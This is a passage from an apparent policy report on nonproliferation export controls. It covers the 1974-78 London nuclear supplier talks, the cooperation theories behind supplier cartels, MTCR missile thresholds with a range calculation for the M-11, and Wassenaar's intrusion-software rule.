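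These agreements also differ from cartels in what members get for their restraint. A cartel member sells at a higher price, while a supplier that refuses to sell an enrichment plant may get only security, which suppliers that don't restrain themselves also enjoy. A supplier could sell to the one recipient it doesn't fear and still benefit from its rivals' refusals elsewhere. Stigler thought that fixing each firm's market share was probably the most efficient way to prevent secret price cuts. An outright ban in effect fixes every share at zero, which makes any sale an obvious breach but leaves members with no sales to divide.

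### Competing explanations of supplier cooperation

The game takes the payoffs as given. Scholars disagree about what changes them, and so about when suppliers will cooperate.

Gheorghe argues that competition among suppliers matters most. Buyers can play rival sellers off against each other to get lower prices, larger reactors or weaker conditions. The great powers, which she calls "thwarters", want to stop this by organising the suppliers into a cartel, which is easiest when one power dominates and hardest when several are intense rivals. She tested this with a record of who supplied 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons in the 30 years to 1974, a period in which she judges American-Soviet rivalry to have been intense. Two did so in the 16 years after the superpowers began working together in the NSG.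 North Korea was the only one between 1991 and 2014, when the United States was the sole great power.

The pattern fits Gheorghe's theory, but the count of new nuclear states depends heavily on where the periods divide. India's test, which led to the NSG, came in 1974, the last year of the early period. If the periods divided a year earlier, the count would be six states in 29 years and three in 17, and most of the slowdown would disappear. The sales record is stronger evidence, since transfers of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after 1975. Gheorghe also gives the NSG more power than it claims to have, since in her account one member's objection stops a transfer.

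In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, Coe and Vaynman (2015) argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded because their first nuclear-armed allies, such as France and China, had become harder to manage. This experience raised the value of joint restraint for both superpowers. Working together let them share the burden of coercing reluctant states and kept either from exploiting the other's restraint. In this account, that burden was manageable only because most states were willing to give up nuclear weapons if others did. Coe and Vaynman found support in the NPT negotiations and in data on how the superpowers treated states that failed to join or comply.

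The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts this account of their motives. In *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews introduced by Maddux (2017), he argues that the superpowers came together because each could now destroy the other, and that Moscow worried more about West Germany than about China. Either explanation would make joint restraint more valuable. Collusion also had limits once another interest became more pressing. Another reviewer, Hal Brands, quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, as saying that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme, but that "we will now set that aside for the time being".

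Colgan and Miller, in *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), ask why the superpowers began exporting nuclear technology. They treat each superpower as the head of a hierarchy of weaker states and identify three ways one hierarchy can affect the other: competitive shaming, outbidding and cooperation between the two leaders. A buyer may offer an alliance in exchange for technology, but in outbidding the supplier is the one trying to win an ally. On this view, a sale can be worth making even at a commercial loss, so a higher price for restraint would not be enough to stop it.

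The dates fit the accounts of Coe and Vaynman, and of Colgan and Miller, better than a simple link between rivalry and weak regulation. The superpowers created the IAEA together in the 1950s and agreed the NPT in 1968, both during what Gheorghe classes as a period of intense rivalry. But her focus on commerce helps to explain why those steps were not enough. The NPT did not forbid the sale of enrichment or reprocessing plants, and suppliers still had commercial reasons to compete, so restraining those sales required a separate agreement among them.

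Two books from 1992 explain how a leading state can win over reluctant partners. Lisa Martin's *Coercive Cooperation* examined 99 cases of economic sanctions and found that other states joined more readily when the leading state accepted costs itself and when an international institution was involved. Sanctions pose the same problem as restraint agreements, because some partners would rather keep selling. Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* traces much of CoCom's strength and weakness to how well the United States led it. The United States was giving its allies aid, and the Battle Act of 1951 threatened to cut off countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. In the game, rewards such as aid raise the value of refusing a sale, and threats such as the Battle Act reduce what a defector can expect after discovery.

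Work on the arms trade also considers how buyers respond. *The arms trade and arms control* (Levine and Smith, 1995) models a few suppliers who care about both profit and security, selling to many buyers who worry about their neighbours. It assesses a supplier cartel that would tax arms exports and pay the proceeds to the recipients. The tax would raise the price, which a restraint agreement otherwise fails to do, but the buyers would receive the money. Levine and Smith (2000) warn in *Arms Export Controls and Proliferation* that controls can give a buyer more reason to invest in producing weapons itself. If it does, the suppliers lose the sale and also the security they hoped to gain by forgoing it.

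These theories have gloomy implications now that China is a third major power. Gheorghe's data end in 2014, but she expects suppliers to compete more fiercely in a world of several rival powers, a warning she repeats in *Market of Doom*. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) likewise argues that growing rivalry is eroding the cooperation behind non-proliferation. The history of the IAEA and the NPT gives some reason to doubt this pessimism, since rivals agreed to create both when they thought the spread of nuclear weapons threatened them too.

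### Remedies and the payoffs they change

A government designing an agreement can look for the payoff that makes a particular supplier likely to defect and try to change it. The table starts from the game in which a breach stays hidden for three rounds.

| Remedy | What it changes | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.79 |
| Faster detection | The defector earns 10 for one round instead of three | 0.50 |
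| Compensation worth 2 per round | Joint restraint rises from 6 to 8 | 0.63 |
| A penalty worth 2 per round after discovery | The defector's later payoff falls from 2 to 0 | 0.74 |
| A smaller group that detects a breach after two rounds | The defector earns 10 for two rounds instead of three | 0.71 if the excluded supplier never sells, 0.83 if it has an even chance of selling |

Faster detection helps most here. Members would need a penalty of 24 points per round, more than twice the value of the original contract, to achieve as much by penalties alone. Rules that make members notify one another of refusals and sales shorten the period in which a defector can profit. But members may have good reasons to keep what they learn among themselves. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), a study of nuclear non-proliferation, argues that publicising violations can weaken a regime, because doing so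 reveals how common violations are and makes other states feel more threatened.

Compensation suits a supplier that dislikes the sale but needs the money. It could be cash, other orders or help for the industry concerned. The leading state usually has to pay, which gives suppliers a reason to exaggerate their interest in selling. It is also expensive to compensate a supplier that places little value on security. In the original game, a supplier whose stake is 3 would need 3 points per round just to match an ordinary member.

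A threat to punish a supplier can be carried out only after the sale is discovered, so it does little against a sale that stays secret for years. The threat must also be credible. A supplier that provides bases or votes to the state making the threat may reasonably expect to be forgiven. Pakistan was forgiven for a time as a recipient of sensitive technology.

A smaller membership can make it easier to share intelligence, and it removes suppliers that would never keep the agreement, but those suppliers can still sell. In the table, a smaller group that detects breaches a round sooner is better off only if the supplier it leaves out is unlikely to sell. If that supplier has an even chance of selling, the members need a discount factor of 0.83, up from 0.79.

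## Bringing rival exporters to agree: the London nuclear talks of 1974 to 1978

In 1974 the United States decided that an agreement on nuclear exports had to include France, and it then had to negotiate largely on French terms. The talks began in London in April 1975 and produced the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Declassified American and British documents show the bargaining in detail. France closed most of its own nuclear records to researchers in 2008, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). Much of the evidence about French motives therefore comes from the governments that were negotiating with France.

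### India's test and the gap in the rules

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, and India had also used American heavy water. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) notes that the reactor had no safeguards, partly because Canada had agreed to the sale before the IAEA existed. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

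American officials had noticed the weaknesses in the rules before India's nuclear test. In March 1974 they drew up a plan, which the Wilson Center has published as *Action Plan for Implementing National Security Decision Memorandum 235*, because they thought the Zangger Committee had too few members and too narrow a remit. The committee's trigger list covered nuclear material and equipment but not technology, such as the know-how for enriching uranium or for reprocessing (extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel). France had refused to sign the NPT and did not belong to the committee, so it could sell listed equipment without safeguards to other states outside the treaty. The officials feared that other suppliers would then stop following the list. They already wanted talks among suppliers, and India's test got senior politicians interested.

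Western suppliers had tried to coordinate before. They met in the 1960s after India began looking for a power reactor, but France insisted on judging exports case by case, and they set up no common system.

Kissinger did not want the United States to go "charging around the world, like Don Quixote" over a danger that threatened fifty other countries first, but on 2 August 1974 he agreed to approach Moscow and Paris. His advisers then offered him a choice between a large, well-publicised conference and a quiet meeting of the most advanced nuclear suppliers. He chose the quiet meeting, probably because a small group would be easier to manage and more likely to agree.

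That autumn the United States sent the other six governments a list of proposals. Recipients would promise to use their purchases peacefully, accept IAEA safeguards on them and protect them against theft. Suppliers would show "special restraint" over weapons-grade material and over enrichment and reprocessing, and might set stricter conditions for regions at risk of conflict.

### What the seven founders wanted

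The United States was losing its hold on the nuclear export market. Sarkar (2019), in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, reports that France's share of nuclear plants exported to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 percent in 1965–69 to 18 percent in 1975–79, and West Germany's from 7.5 to 20 percent. In December 1974 an American government study warned that customers could soon turn to suppliers with looser controls. Washington therefore wanted common rules while it still had influence. The Europeans suspected it also wanted to protect its sales. The American halt to new orders for enriched uranium had encouraged them to develop fuel technologies they could export.

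Canada wanted full-scope safeguards, meaning international inspection of all of a recipient's nuclear activities, not only the item sold. Britain, which chaired the talks, also favoured them, but it wanted a text that all seven participants could accept and that would not affect its own status as a nuclear weapon state or burden its industry.

The Soviet Union exported little nuclear technology, but American officials assumed it should take part because it had helped sponsor the NPT and had been careful about its nuclear exports. They planned to reassure Moscow that its allies could join later, since at first it would be the only Communist state at the talks. Japan's aims are harder to establish. It depended on American enriched uranium, had not answered the invitation by December 1974 and was unlikely to join without France.

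West Germany wanted export orders because domestic demand for reactors was falling and protesters were occupying building sites. The economics ministry, which issued export licences, and the research ministry both opposed tighter controls. Bonn said it would attend the talks only if all the key suppliers did, so its attendance depended on France's.

The French government was divided. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, elected president in May 1974, worried about the spread of nuclear weapons and wanted better relations with Washington. His prime minister, Jacques Chirac, supported an active export policy, as did the French Atomic Energy Commission. Chirac's Gaullist party also believed that more nuclear-armed states would weaken the superpowers and give countries like France more freedom to act. French diplomats didn't want France to join what looked like a "cartel" of nuclear haves, or to be seen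 as the only country at a conference resisting controls.

### The terms France obtained

France's first response was discouraging. At the end of November 1974, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Embassy Paris telegram 28641*, French officials asked whether anyone could still restrict a technology already in the public domain, like reprocessing. They opposed multinational rule-making and preferred bilateral talks. They also disclosed that they were negotiating to sell reprocessing plants to Pakistan and South Korea.

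Giscard and President Ford made more progress when they met on Martinique in December. They discussed uniform rules without a central licensing body, according to a summary of their *Memorandum of Conversation* (2023). That suited France, which did not want a nuclear version of CoCom, where any member could veto another's exports.

The following spring France said it would attend only if the group decided by consensus, left contracts already signed unaffected, and kept its meetings confidential. Sarkar adds that France wanted each government to apply the rules itself and to be free to withdraw. Kissinger accepted consensus, confidentiality and the exemption for existing contracts in a letter sent shortly before the first meeting, in late April 1975. French officials had predicted that the result would be the "least common denominator". George Vest, a senior American negotiator, acknowledged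 that this was "the nature of such activities".

*Memorandum From David Elliott and Jan Lodal of the National Security Council*, sent to Kissinger, describes general support among the seven at that first meeting for promises not to make explosives, IAEA safeguards on exports, physical security, and applying the same conditions if a recipient passed the goods on. The main dispute concerned enrichment and reprocessing. France would not make such exports conditional on full-scope safeguards, and West Germany generally supported France. The other suppliers, whatever their own views, would not accept stricter conditions than France did.

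Safeguards on the item sold leave a recipient free to run a separate plant without inspection, provided it uses its own equipment and material. Full-scope safeguards would close that gap. France, however, considered them "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", and it had refused to sign the NPT itself. Before the third meeting, in September 1975, Britain estimated that four of the seven exporters supported full-scope safeguards and that two more would accept them if France did.

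Britain looked for a compromise. One idea was "contamination", under which any facility that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards. Another was to require full-scope safeguards only from countries that bought sensitive equipment. Neither led to an agreement, and France promised only to consider full-scope safeguards in future.

In a memorandum before the September meeting, Elliott and Lodal told Kissinger that the agreement within reach would allow West Germany's sale to Brazil and France's sales to South Korea and Pakistan to go ahead. They wrote that the United States could hold out for stronger rules and could probably isolate France and West Germany. But its own civilian exports gave it little leverage over either country, it had promised not to isolate France, and the talks might collapse. Kissinger approved their advice to keep compromising.

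France also expected favours. It asked for easier CoCom treatment of reactor sales to the Soviet Union, fewer American controls on French reactors built under American licences, and permission to leave depleted uranium in the Soviet Union after enrichment there. The United States moved towards the French position on all three. In May 1976 Kissinger also advised Ford to let an American company sell an advanced computer to France's nuclear weapons programme, as an exception to a policy dating from 1964. He hoped that France would then help tighten the supplier rules. Elliott and Lodal had admitted, however, that they did not know whether favours would change French policy.

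The suppliers finished their guidelines in November 1975, agreeing to require IAEA safeguards on everything on the trigger list, which now included technology. A recipient could not use a supplied plant to enrich uranium above 20 percent without the supplier's consent. However, suppliers promised only "restraint" in enrichment and reprocessing exports. The United States had wanted to make supplier involvement in running enrichment and reprocessing plants compulsory, but the final text only encouraged it. The State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* records that Brent Scowcroft, Ford's national security adviser, wrote "Looks like clear progress" on the report of the agreement. It was progress, since a year earlier Washington had not known whether France would apply any safeguards at all.

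### Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan

West Germany signed its agreement with Brazil in June 1975, two months after the first London meeting. Kraftwerk Union promised at least eight reactors and a full set of fuel-cycle facilities, including enrichment and reprocessing. The deal was worth 10 to 12 billion marks and was West Germany's largest single export order yet. Brazil had a military government and had not signed the NPT, but it accepted IAEA safeguards on the deal.

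The Ford administration complained privately, and West German officials replied that Washington had not stated its opposition before they signed. President Carter, who took office in January 1977, made the dispute public and held several rounds of high-level talks to try to end the agreement. A British file from that month, *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023), records that both West Germany and Brazil had resisted dropping the sensitive items. The contract survived, and in 1977 Kraftwerk Union also decided to give Brazil blueprints for reactors and reprocessing facilities. Nobody has established whether Brazil's secret weapons programme, which began in 1978, used them.

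South Korea wanted to buy a pilot reprocessing plant from the French firm Saint-Gobain. In mid-1975, *Memorandum From Jan Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* set out several ways to press South Korea to cancel. The United States could hold up an Export-Import Bank loan for South Korea's second American-built power reactor, and it claimed a veto over the reprocessing of fuel from American-built reactors. Canada was negotiating to sell South Korea a reactor and might make the sale depend on South Korea giving up reprocessing. Washington could also offer South Korea a part in a regional plant under multinational control. France did not object to cancelling if someone repaid the roughly $4 million that Saint-Gobain had spent. South Korea gave up the contract in January 1976.

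Lodal and Elliott worried that the London talks could undermine this kind of pressure. The suppliers were moving toward much looser rules than the United States was demanding of South Korea. Once they reached an agreement, South Korea might buy a plant from West Germany within the rules, and American firms could ask to sell on the same terms.

France's sale to Pakistan soon ran into a similar difficulty. Pakistan had signed a contract with the French firm SGN for a prototype reprocessing plant in December 1974 and accepted IAEA safeguards on the project in March 1976. When Kissinger objected that month, the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, replied that the sale was in keeping with the London principles, according to the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*. He had a good case, since the guidelines called for restraint without defining it and did not cover existing contracts.

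Kissinger travelled to Pakistan and France in August 1976 to stop the sale, and Chirac publicly refused to discuss it with Washington. Indian diplomats thought Kissinger's publicity made it harder for Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to give up the plant without seeming to surrender. In June, Congress had also tightened American law by passing the Symington amendment, which cut off aid to countries that traded in reprocessing or enrichment plants without full-scope safeguards.

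Giscard hoped that Pakistan would cancel first, so that his government would not have to compensate French industry or appear to have yielded to American pressure. His position grew stronger when Chirac resigned at the end of August, and he set up a council to supervise the Atomic Energy Commission's exports. By January 1977 France was willing to cancel, but British officials thought Pakistan would not agree before its election on 7 March. According to Stewart, France told Pakistan that month that it was cancelling.

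South Korea gave way first because it depended most on the United States for loans, reactors and defence. France was also willing to give up that sale. West Germany defended its contract with Brazil as firmly as Brazil did. The French sale to Pakistan ended only after French domestic politics had changed, and by then Pakistan was also working on uranium enrichment.

### The proposed moratorium

Because the guidelines let all three sales proceed, the United States began looking for a stronger commitment. In Bonn in May 1976, Kissinger proposed that suppliers temporarily stop selling reprocessing plants, and said he thought Giscard would agree. He rejected the idea that a supplier could keep control by running a plant jointly with the buyer, since the buyer could always expel the supplier. Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the West German foreign minister, called the proposal "very difficult". His officials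 offered further talks but wanted to exempt their deals with Brazil and Iran, which would have defeated the proposal's immediate purpose.

The Americans took a softer version to London in June. Vest (1976), in *George Vest to the Secretary of State, 'London Nuclear Suppliers Meeting'*, reported wide support for a "long term and stable regime of restraint" on enrichment and reprocessing exports. France was supportive, but West Germany was uncomfortable. In October, before Ford announced a new policy on reprocessing, British officials persuaded the Americans to speak of restraint instead of a moratorium. A suppliers' study group met that month but reached no clear conclusion.

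Individual governments made the commitments instead. France declared in December 1976 that it would not authorise new sales of reprocessing plants. West Germany followed in June 1977, after some of its officials had concluded that Carter's opposition would make future sales impossible anyway. Its declaration quietly ended a planned reprocessing sale to Iran but left the Brazilian contract untouched.

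France gave up less than West Germany did under the commitment. It needed reactors at home and could earn money by reprocessing foreign customers' fuel on its own territory instead of exporting reprocessing plants, while West German firms depended more on exports. The French declaration may not have ended all help, since Kroenig's list of sensitive assistance includes French help to Egypt with reprocessing in 1980.

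### Publication and fourteen years without a meeting

By 1977 the group had grown to 15 governments, including East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Press leaks had made its secrecy hard to defend, and companies needed to know the rules. The State Department hesitated to publish guidelines that did not require full-scope safeguards, but it also wanted to answer complaints in developing countries about a "secret cartel". In September 1977 the members agreed to send the guidelines to the IAEA, which published them in February 1978 as INFCIRC/254.

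The full group did not meet again until March 1991. Carter's officials had pressed for full-scope safeguards in 1977, and France, again fearing isolation, had talked of withdrawing. Carter cared most about reprocessing and turned to a new international study of nuclear fuel that included buyers as well as sellers. Joseph Nye, who ran his non-proliferation policy, later told Stewart that the study had put off the question of full-scope safeguards indefinitely. West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union wanted the group to keep meeting, but France argued that more meetings would revive developing countries' suspicions.

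The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme brought the members back together in The Hague. In 1992, France joined the NPT and the group adopted full-scope safeguards.

### Two judgements of the outcome

Sarkar concludes that the United States had only partial success with its allies, and did better with France than with West Germany. Washington had favours to trade with France, and Giscard's government could control a largely state-run industry. West Germany was already in the NPT and under American military protection, so the United States had less to offer it. Several firms, backed by two ministries, also had an interest in West Germany's exports. The NPEC's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* likewise describes the American record with Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan as mixed.

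The case of the Berlin firm Borsig supports Sarkar's caution. Canada and the United States refused to license compressors for an Indian heavy water plant, but in July 1975 West Germany approved an equivalent sale by Borsig. After long American pressure, Bonn tightened its export list, and the deal fell through in 1978. By then India had already dropped its plans to buy the compressors and was making the parts itself, probably with East European help. Sarkar also reports a belief that SGN had given Pakistan blueprints for the reprocessing plant before the contract ended. A former French official replied that Pakistan's failure to finish the plant showed how little the blueprints were worth.

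Sarkar may give the favours too much credit for the change in French policy. Giscard had his own reasons to restrain exports, and his position was stronger after Chirac left. Sarkar also applies a strict standard of success, emphasising that the risks remained, but Gheorghe's sales record, described earlier, shows a sharp fall in transfers of enrichment and reprocessing plants after 1975. The guidelines failed to stop existing contracts but may have helped to discourage new ones.

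Stewart argues that the group became functional only in the 1990s. In the 1970s it agreed on a list and some conditions, but it did not adopt full-scope safeguards, control dual-use goods or set up a way to share information about suspicious purchases. He mainly blames France's refusal to accept full-scope safeguards.

Stewart's best evidence concerns inverters, electrical devices with ordinary industrial uses that can also drive centrifuges. Britain suspected as early as 1976 that Pakistan was trying to buy them, but did not bring them under export control or approach other governments until 1978. It contacted five governments whose firms it believed made suitable inverters, then six more whose countries it thought could make them. Stewart thinks regular meetings would probably have made such coordination easier.

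Further meetings might have helped less than Stewart suggests. Britain did not want to tell the Soviet Union, a founding member, about Pakistan's purchases because it feared Moscow would exploit the issue. It would probably have approached its allies privately even if the group had been meeting. France was also not solely responsible for the long gap between meetings. In May 1978 French officials said they saw no need for another meeting but would not block one if the others wanted it. Stewart is more persuasive about dual-use goods, which the group could have discussed without agreeing on full-scope safeguards. Members adopted their own controls on these goods at different times, and the coverage was patchy.

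### Lessons for a negotiator

Secrecy helped France make concessions. During the talks it told Washington privately that it would require buyers to put future reprocessing plants under safeguards, even plants built without outside help. American officials kept this from other countries to avoid offending France, according to *Page 36 from FCO 66751* (2023). In October 1976 the new French foreign minister, Louis de Guiringaud, asked Ford for advance notice of any American statement so that France could announce its policy first and look independent. But secrecy also made developing countries more suspicious, and publishing the rules three years after the talks began did not end their suspicions. Negotiators could keep the bargaining private but agree at the start to publish the final rules.

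The order in which countries join also matters. West Germany would attend only if France did, so persuading France brought in both. The founders then agreed on the text before inviting other countries. American officials had feared that admitting the Netherlands earlier would reopen the discussions, and that the Dutch might insist on selling enrichment technology only to NPT members, a condition France would have rejected. Objections to particular sales also need to come early. After the dispute over Brazil, Kissinger raised his concerns about West Germany's planned sale to Iran before the contract was signed.

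Exempting existing contracts encourages suppliers to sign contracts before the rules take effect. The exemption protected France's contracts with South Korea and Pakistan, and the guidelines came too late to stop West Germany's deal with Brazil, though there's no evidence that West Germany hurried the deal to avoid them. A temporary halt to new contracts, starting when the invitations go out, would reduce the problem, but a reluctant supplier might then refuse to attend. Compensation is another option while the sums are small. Repaying Saint-Gobain's $4 million would have been easier than replacing a 10-billion-mark order.

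To include France, the group went without a requirement for full-scope safeguards for some 17 years. This concession was probably right in 1975, since without France the group would also have lost West Germany and probably Japan. Leaving it open-ended was harder to justify. The United States could have asked for a fixed date to review full-scope safeguards, and for regular meetings on other subjects in the meantime. A supplier can also adopt stricter rules than the group's, as the United States did in 1978 when Congress made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports. But it may lose business to a member that keeps to the minimum. When the new law complicated American supplies to India and South Africa, France became the alternative supplier.

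## Choosing what to control and on what conditions to sell

The London suppliers' promise of "restraint" was too vague to rule out any particular sale. A tighter agreement needs to specify which items it controls and what governments must do when a buyer wants one of them.

### The missile threshold

The MTCR's main threshold is the ability of a rocket or drone to carry at least 500 kilograms over at least 300 kilometres. Category I covers complete systems that meet this threshold, their major parts, such as rocket stages and re-entry vehicles, and the plants that make them. Category II covers complete systems that can fly 300 kilometres with a smaller payload, and a long list of components and materials, most of which also have other uses.

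A working group in the US Defense Department proposed both numbers in June 1983. Richard Speier's history of the negotiations, quoted in *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, a paper from the Washington research centre CSIS, explains where they came from. A staff member at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated that the lightest warhead a new nuclear state was likely to build would weigh between 450 and 1,000 kilograms. For the range, the group looked at Korea, the most compact region where it expected such missiles to spread. It judged that a planner there would want about 300 kilometres, enough to keep the launchers well behind the border and still hit targets far beyond it.

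*U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (Wolfsthal, 1994) instead traces the 300-kilometre range to that of the Soviet Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile in history. Both considerations may have played a part. Either way, the threshold was an estimate of what a new nuclear state would need in the 1980s.

The drafters exempted manned aircraft, which can also carry nuclear weapons. A supplier has less reason to respect controls that restrict its own exports but not its rival's, and Wolfsthal argues that this exemption suited the United States better than China. China worried less about missiles than about advanced fighters in its neighbours' air forces, and in 1992 the United States decided to sell 150 F-16s to Taiwan. He calls it a double standard for the United States to sell such aircraft while criticising China's missile exports.

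### Trading payload for range

A missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, so a seller could stay below the control threshold by quoting the range with a heavy one. The MTCR therefore tells governments to consider what a system could do with a different load. The MTCR's annex handbook (2017) defines range as the greatest distance the vehicle could cover with full tanks, whatever limits its data links or operators impose. For a drone, this is the distance of a one-way flight. Payload includes everything on board that doesn't keep the vehicle flying, so the seller of a missile with a separating warhead has to count the re-entry vehicle as well as the explosive.

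China's M-11 missile was the test case. Wolfsthal reports that it could carry 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres, which China argued put it below the 300-kilometre limit. The United States replied that the missile would exceed 300 kilometres with a 500-kilogram load.

A rough calculation supports the American position. CSIS's *DF-11*, a page on the Chinese version of the missile, gives a launch weight of 3,800 kilograms. Suppose that this includes the 800-kilogram payload and that 2,400 kilograms of it is propellant. Ignoring gravity and air resistance while the engine burns, a rocket's final speed is proportional to the natural logarithm of its starting mass divided by its mass when the propellant has gone:

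- with 800 kg: ln(3,800 / 1,400) ≈ 1.00
- with 500 kg: ln(3,500 / 1,100) ≈ 1.16

The lighter load makes the missile about 16 percent faster. Over short distances, range grows with the square of speed, so the new range is

280 km × (1.16 / 1.00)² ≈ 375 km.

The propellant figure is a guess, but any value between 2,000 and 2,600 kilograms gives a range of roughly 360 to 390 kilometres. The simplifications in the calculation matter more than that guess. The CSIS page lists a range of only 280 to 300 kilometres for payloads of 500 to 800 kilograms, which would put the missile exactly on the 300-kilometre line with the lighter load. But the missile needed only 20 more kilometres to reach that line, about a fifth of the calculated gain.

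China accepted the principle in October 1994, in return for an end to American sanctions over its transfers to Pakistan. In the State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, whatever range and payload the maker advertised. This was stricter than the MTCR, which allows rare exceptions. But Wolfsthal points out that Chinese officials never said the M-11 was covered, so the two countries had agreed how to measure a missile but not whether China would stop selling this one.

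### How the line aged

The MTCR's rules still put the largest drones in the same category as ballistic missiles, as possible ways to deliver a nuclear weapon. Armed forces now use such drones mainly for surveillance and conventional strikes, and several countries outside the regime make them.

From 2017 the United States asked the other members to relax the rule. Its 2018 proposal would have moved some slower drones into Category II, and officials revised it repeatedly to meet objections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The change required consensus, which the United States did not get. In July 2020 it announced that it would itself treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as Category II. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* lists the Predator,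 Reaper and Global Hawk among the drones slow enough to qualify.

Speed is a sensible way to separate drones from cruise missiles. According to the MTCR handbook, cruise missiles typically fly at high subsonic speeds, just under 900 kilometres per hour, while most other unmanned aircraft fly at 360 to 640. Speed is a less useful criterion when the concern is chemical and biological weapons, because a slow drone might also be able to spread them.

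The reinterpretation of September 2025 went further. It gets around the agreed threshold, without changing it, by having the State Department review drone exports case by case, as it does sales of fighter aircraft. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Gordon, 2025) reported that the change affected MQ-9 Reapers, among other drones. Kuramitsu adds that it could open the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers.

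The case for relaxing the rule is that American refusals to sell had stopped working. CSIS argues that they encouraged Turkey, South Korea and Israel to build their own drones and missiles and left customers to China, which attaches fewer conditions. Ukraine was flying Turkish drones when Russia invaded in February 2022, and CSIS attributes this to the restrictions on American ones. But the three countries also had their own security reasons to build such weapons, so American refusals may explain only part of their success.

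The main argument against special treatment for drones is the precedent it could set. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that it could later justify relaxing the rules for conventionally armed missiles, since armies increasingly use those too. CSIS now makes almost exactly that case, calling the 2025 change "wholly insufficient" and proposing that the United States supply more missiles to its partners.

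The agreed line hasn't changed. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) keeps the provision on trading range for payload. Two American rules in 2026 eased exports of smaller drones without changing the line. The first, in January, allowed exports of some drones that fly at least 300 kilometres to close allies without individual licences, but not those that can also carry 500 kilograms, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Streamlines Licensing Requirements For Certain Civil UAV Exports* (2026).

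The second, which took effect on 13 August, changed another outdated threshold. Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* explains that most commercial drones had fallen under a control that began at 30 minutes of flight. The Commerce Department raised the threshold for its national security controls to three hours, partly because such drones were available worldwide. It kept strict controls on cheap drones fitted with certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation equipment, because a buyer could remove the valuable part.

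A threshold can also become too lax, because a lighter warhead or more accurate guidance can let a state do serious damage with a missile below the threshold. The MTCR partly addresses this by applying the same strong presumption of denial to a missile of any size if the exporting government judges that the buyer intends to use it for weapons of mass destruction. Numerical thresholds still appeal to drafters because officials can measure range and payload but have to make a judgement about intent. Proposals to control AI by computing power or model size also rely on such thresholds, which need continual revision.

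### A definition that caught defenders

Software has no obvious equivalent of range or payload, so a control list has to describe what it does. In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement added an entry on "intrusion software", aimed at companies selling spyware to repressive governments. Its members defined this as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections. The software also had to extract or alter data, or change how a program runs so that it carries out instructions from outside.

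The entry controlled the systems and programs used to create, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. The drafters hoped this would cover spyware vendors' products without treating everyone with an infected laptop as an exporter of controlled software.

Defenders use the same techniques as spyware vendors. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often proves it by writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the program follow outside instructions. Explaining the exploit to a software company in another country could then count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software. Companies also test their own networks with tools that work much like a spyware vendor's delivery system. Wassenaar exempts information in the public domain, but researchers usually keep a flaw secret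 until the company has fixed it.

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule to apply the entry and received more than 260 comments, many of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands of export licences. That autumn, legal uncertainty about Japan's version of the control led HP to withdraw its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers show companies flaws in their products. The United States dropped its proposal and returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate.

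In amendments completed in December 2017, the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also excluded software that only installs authorised updates, and used the term "command and control" in place of the broader reference to operating or communicating with intrusion software. The United States issued its own rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original entry. The rule included a licence exception for many legitimate security exports.

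Under the revised Wassenaar entry, control depends on why people exchange the information as well as what the code does. This protects most defenders, but a dishonest exporter can falsely claim a protected purpose. Drafters can also adjust a definition by choosing among terms like those in the MTCR annex. There, "specially designed" equipment has no use other than the one named, "designed or modified" equipment may have others, and "usable in" covers anything suitable, even an ordinary military memory circuit. If security researchers had tested the original Wassenaar wording against their daily work before members adopted it, they would probably have found the problem quickly.

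### Five conditions of sale

Suppliers' main options for an item above the control threshold are to refuse it to almost everyone, to assess each buyer individually, or to sell it on terms that make misuse or copying harder.

| Condition | What it is meant to prevent | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption of denial | Routine sales of the most dangerous items | Buyers go elsewhere, or a member reinterprets the rule |
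| Case-by-case review | Sales to buyers with suspicious programmes | Members judge the same buyer differently |
| Full-scope safeguards | An uninspected plant running beside the inspected one | The recipient hides a plant or leaves the NPT |
| The NSG's 2011 criteria | Enrichment and reprocessing sales to states with poor records | A state qualifies and later changes course |
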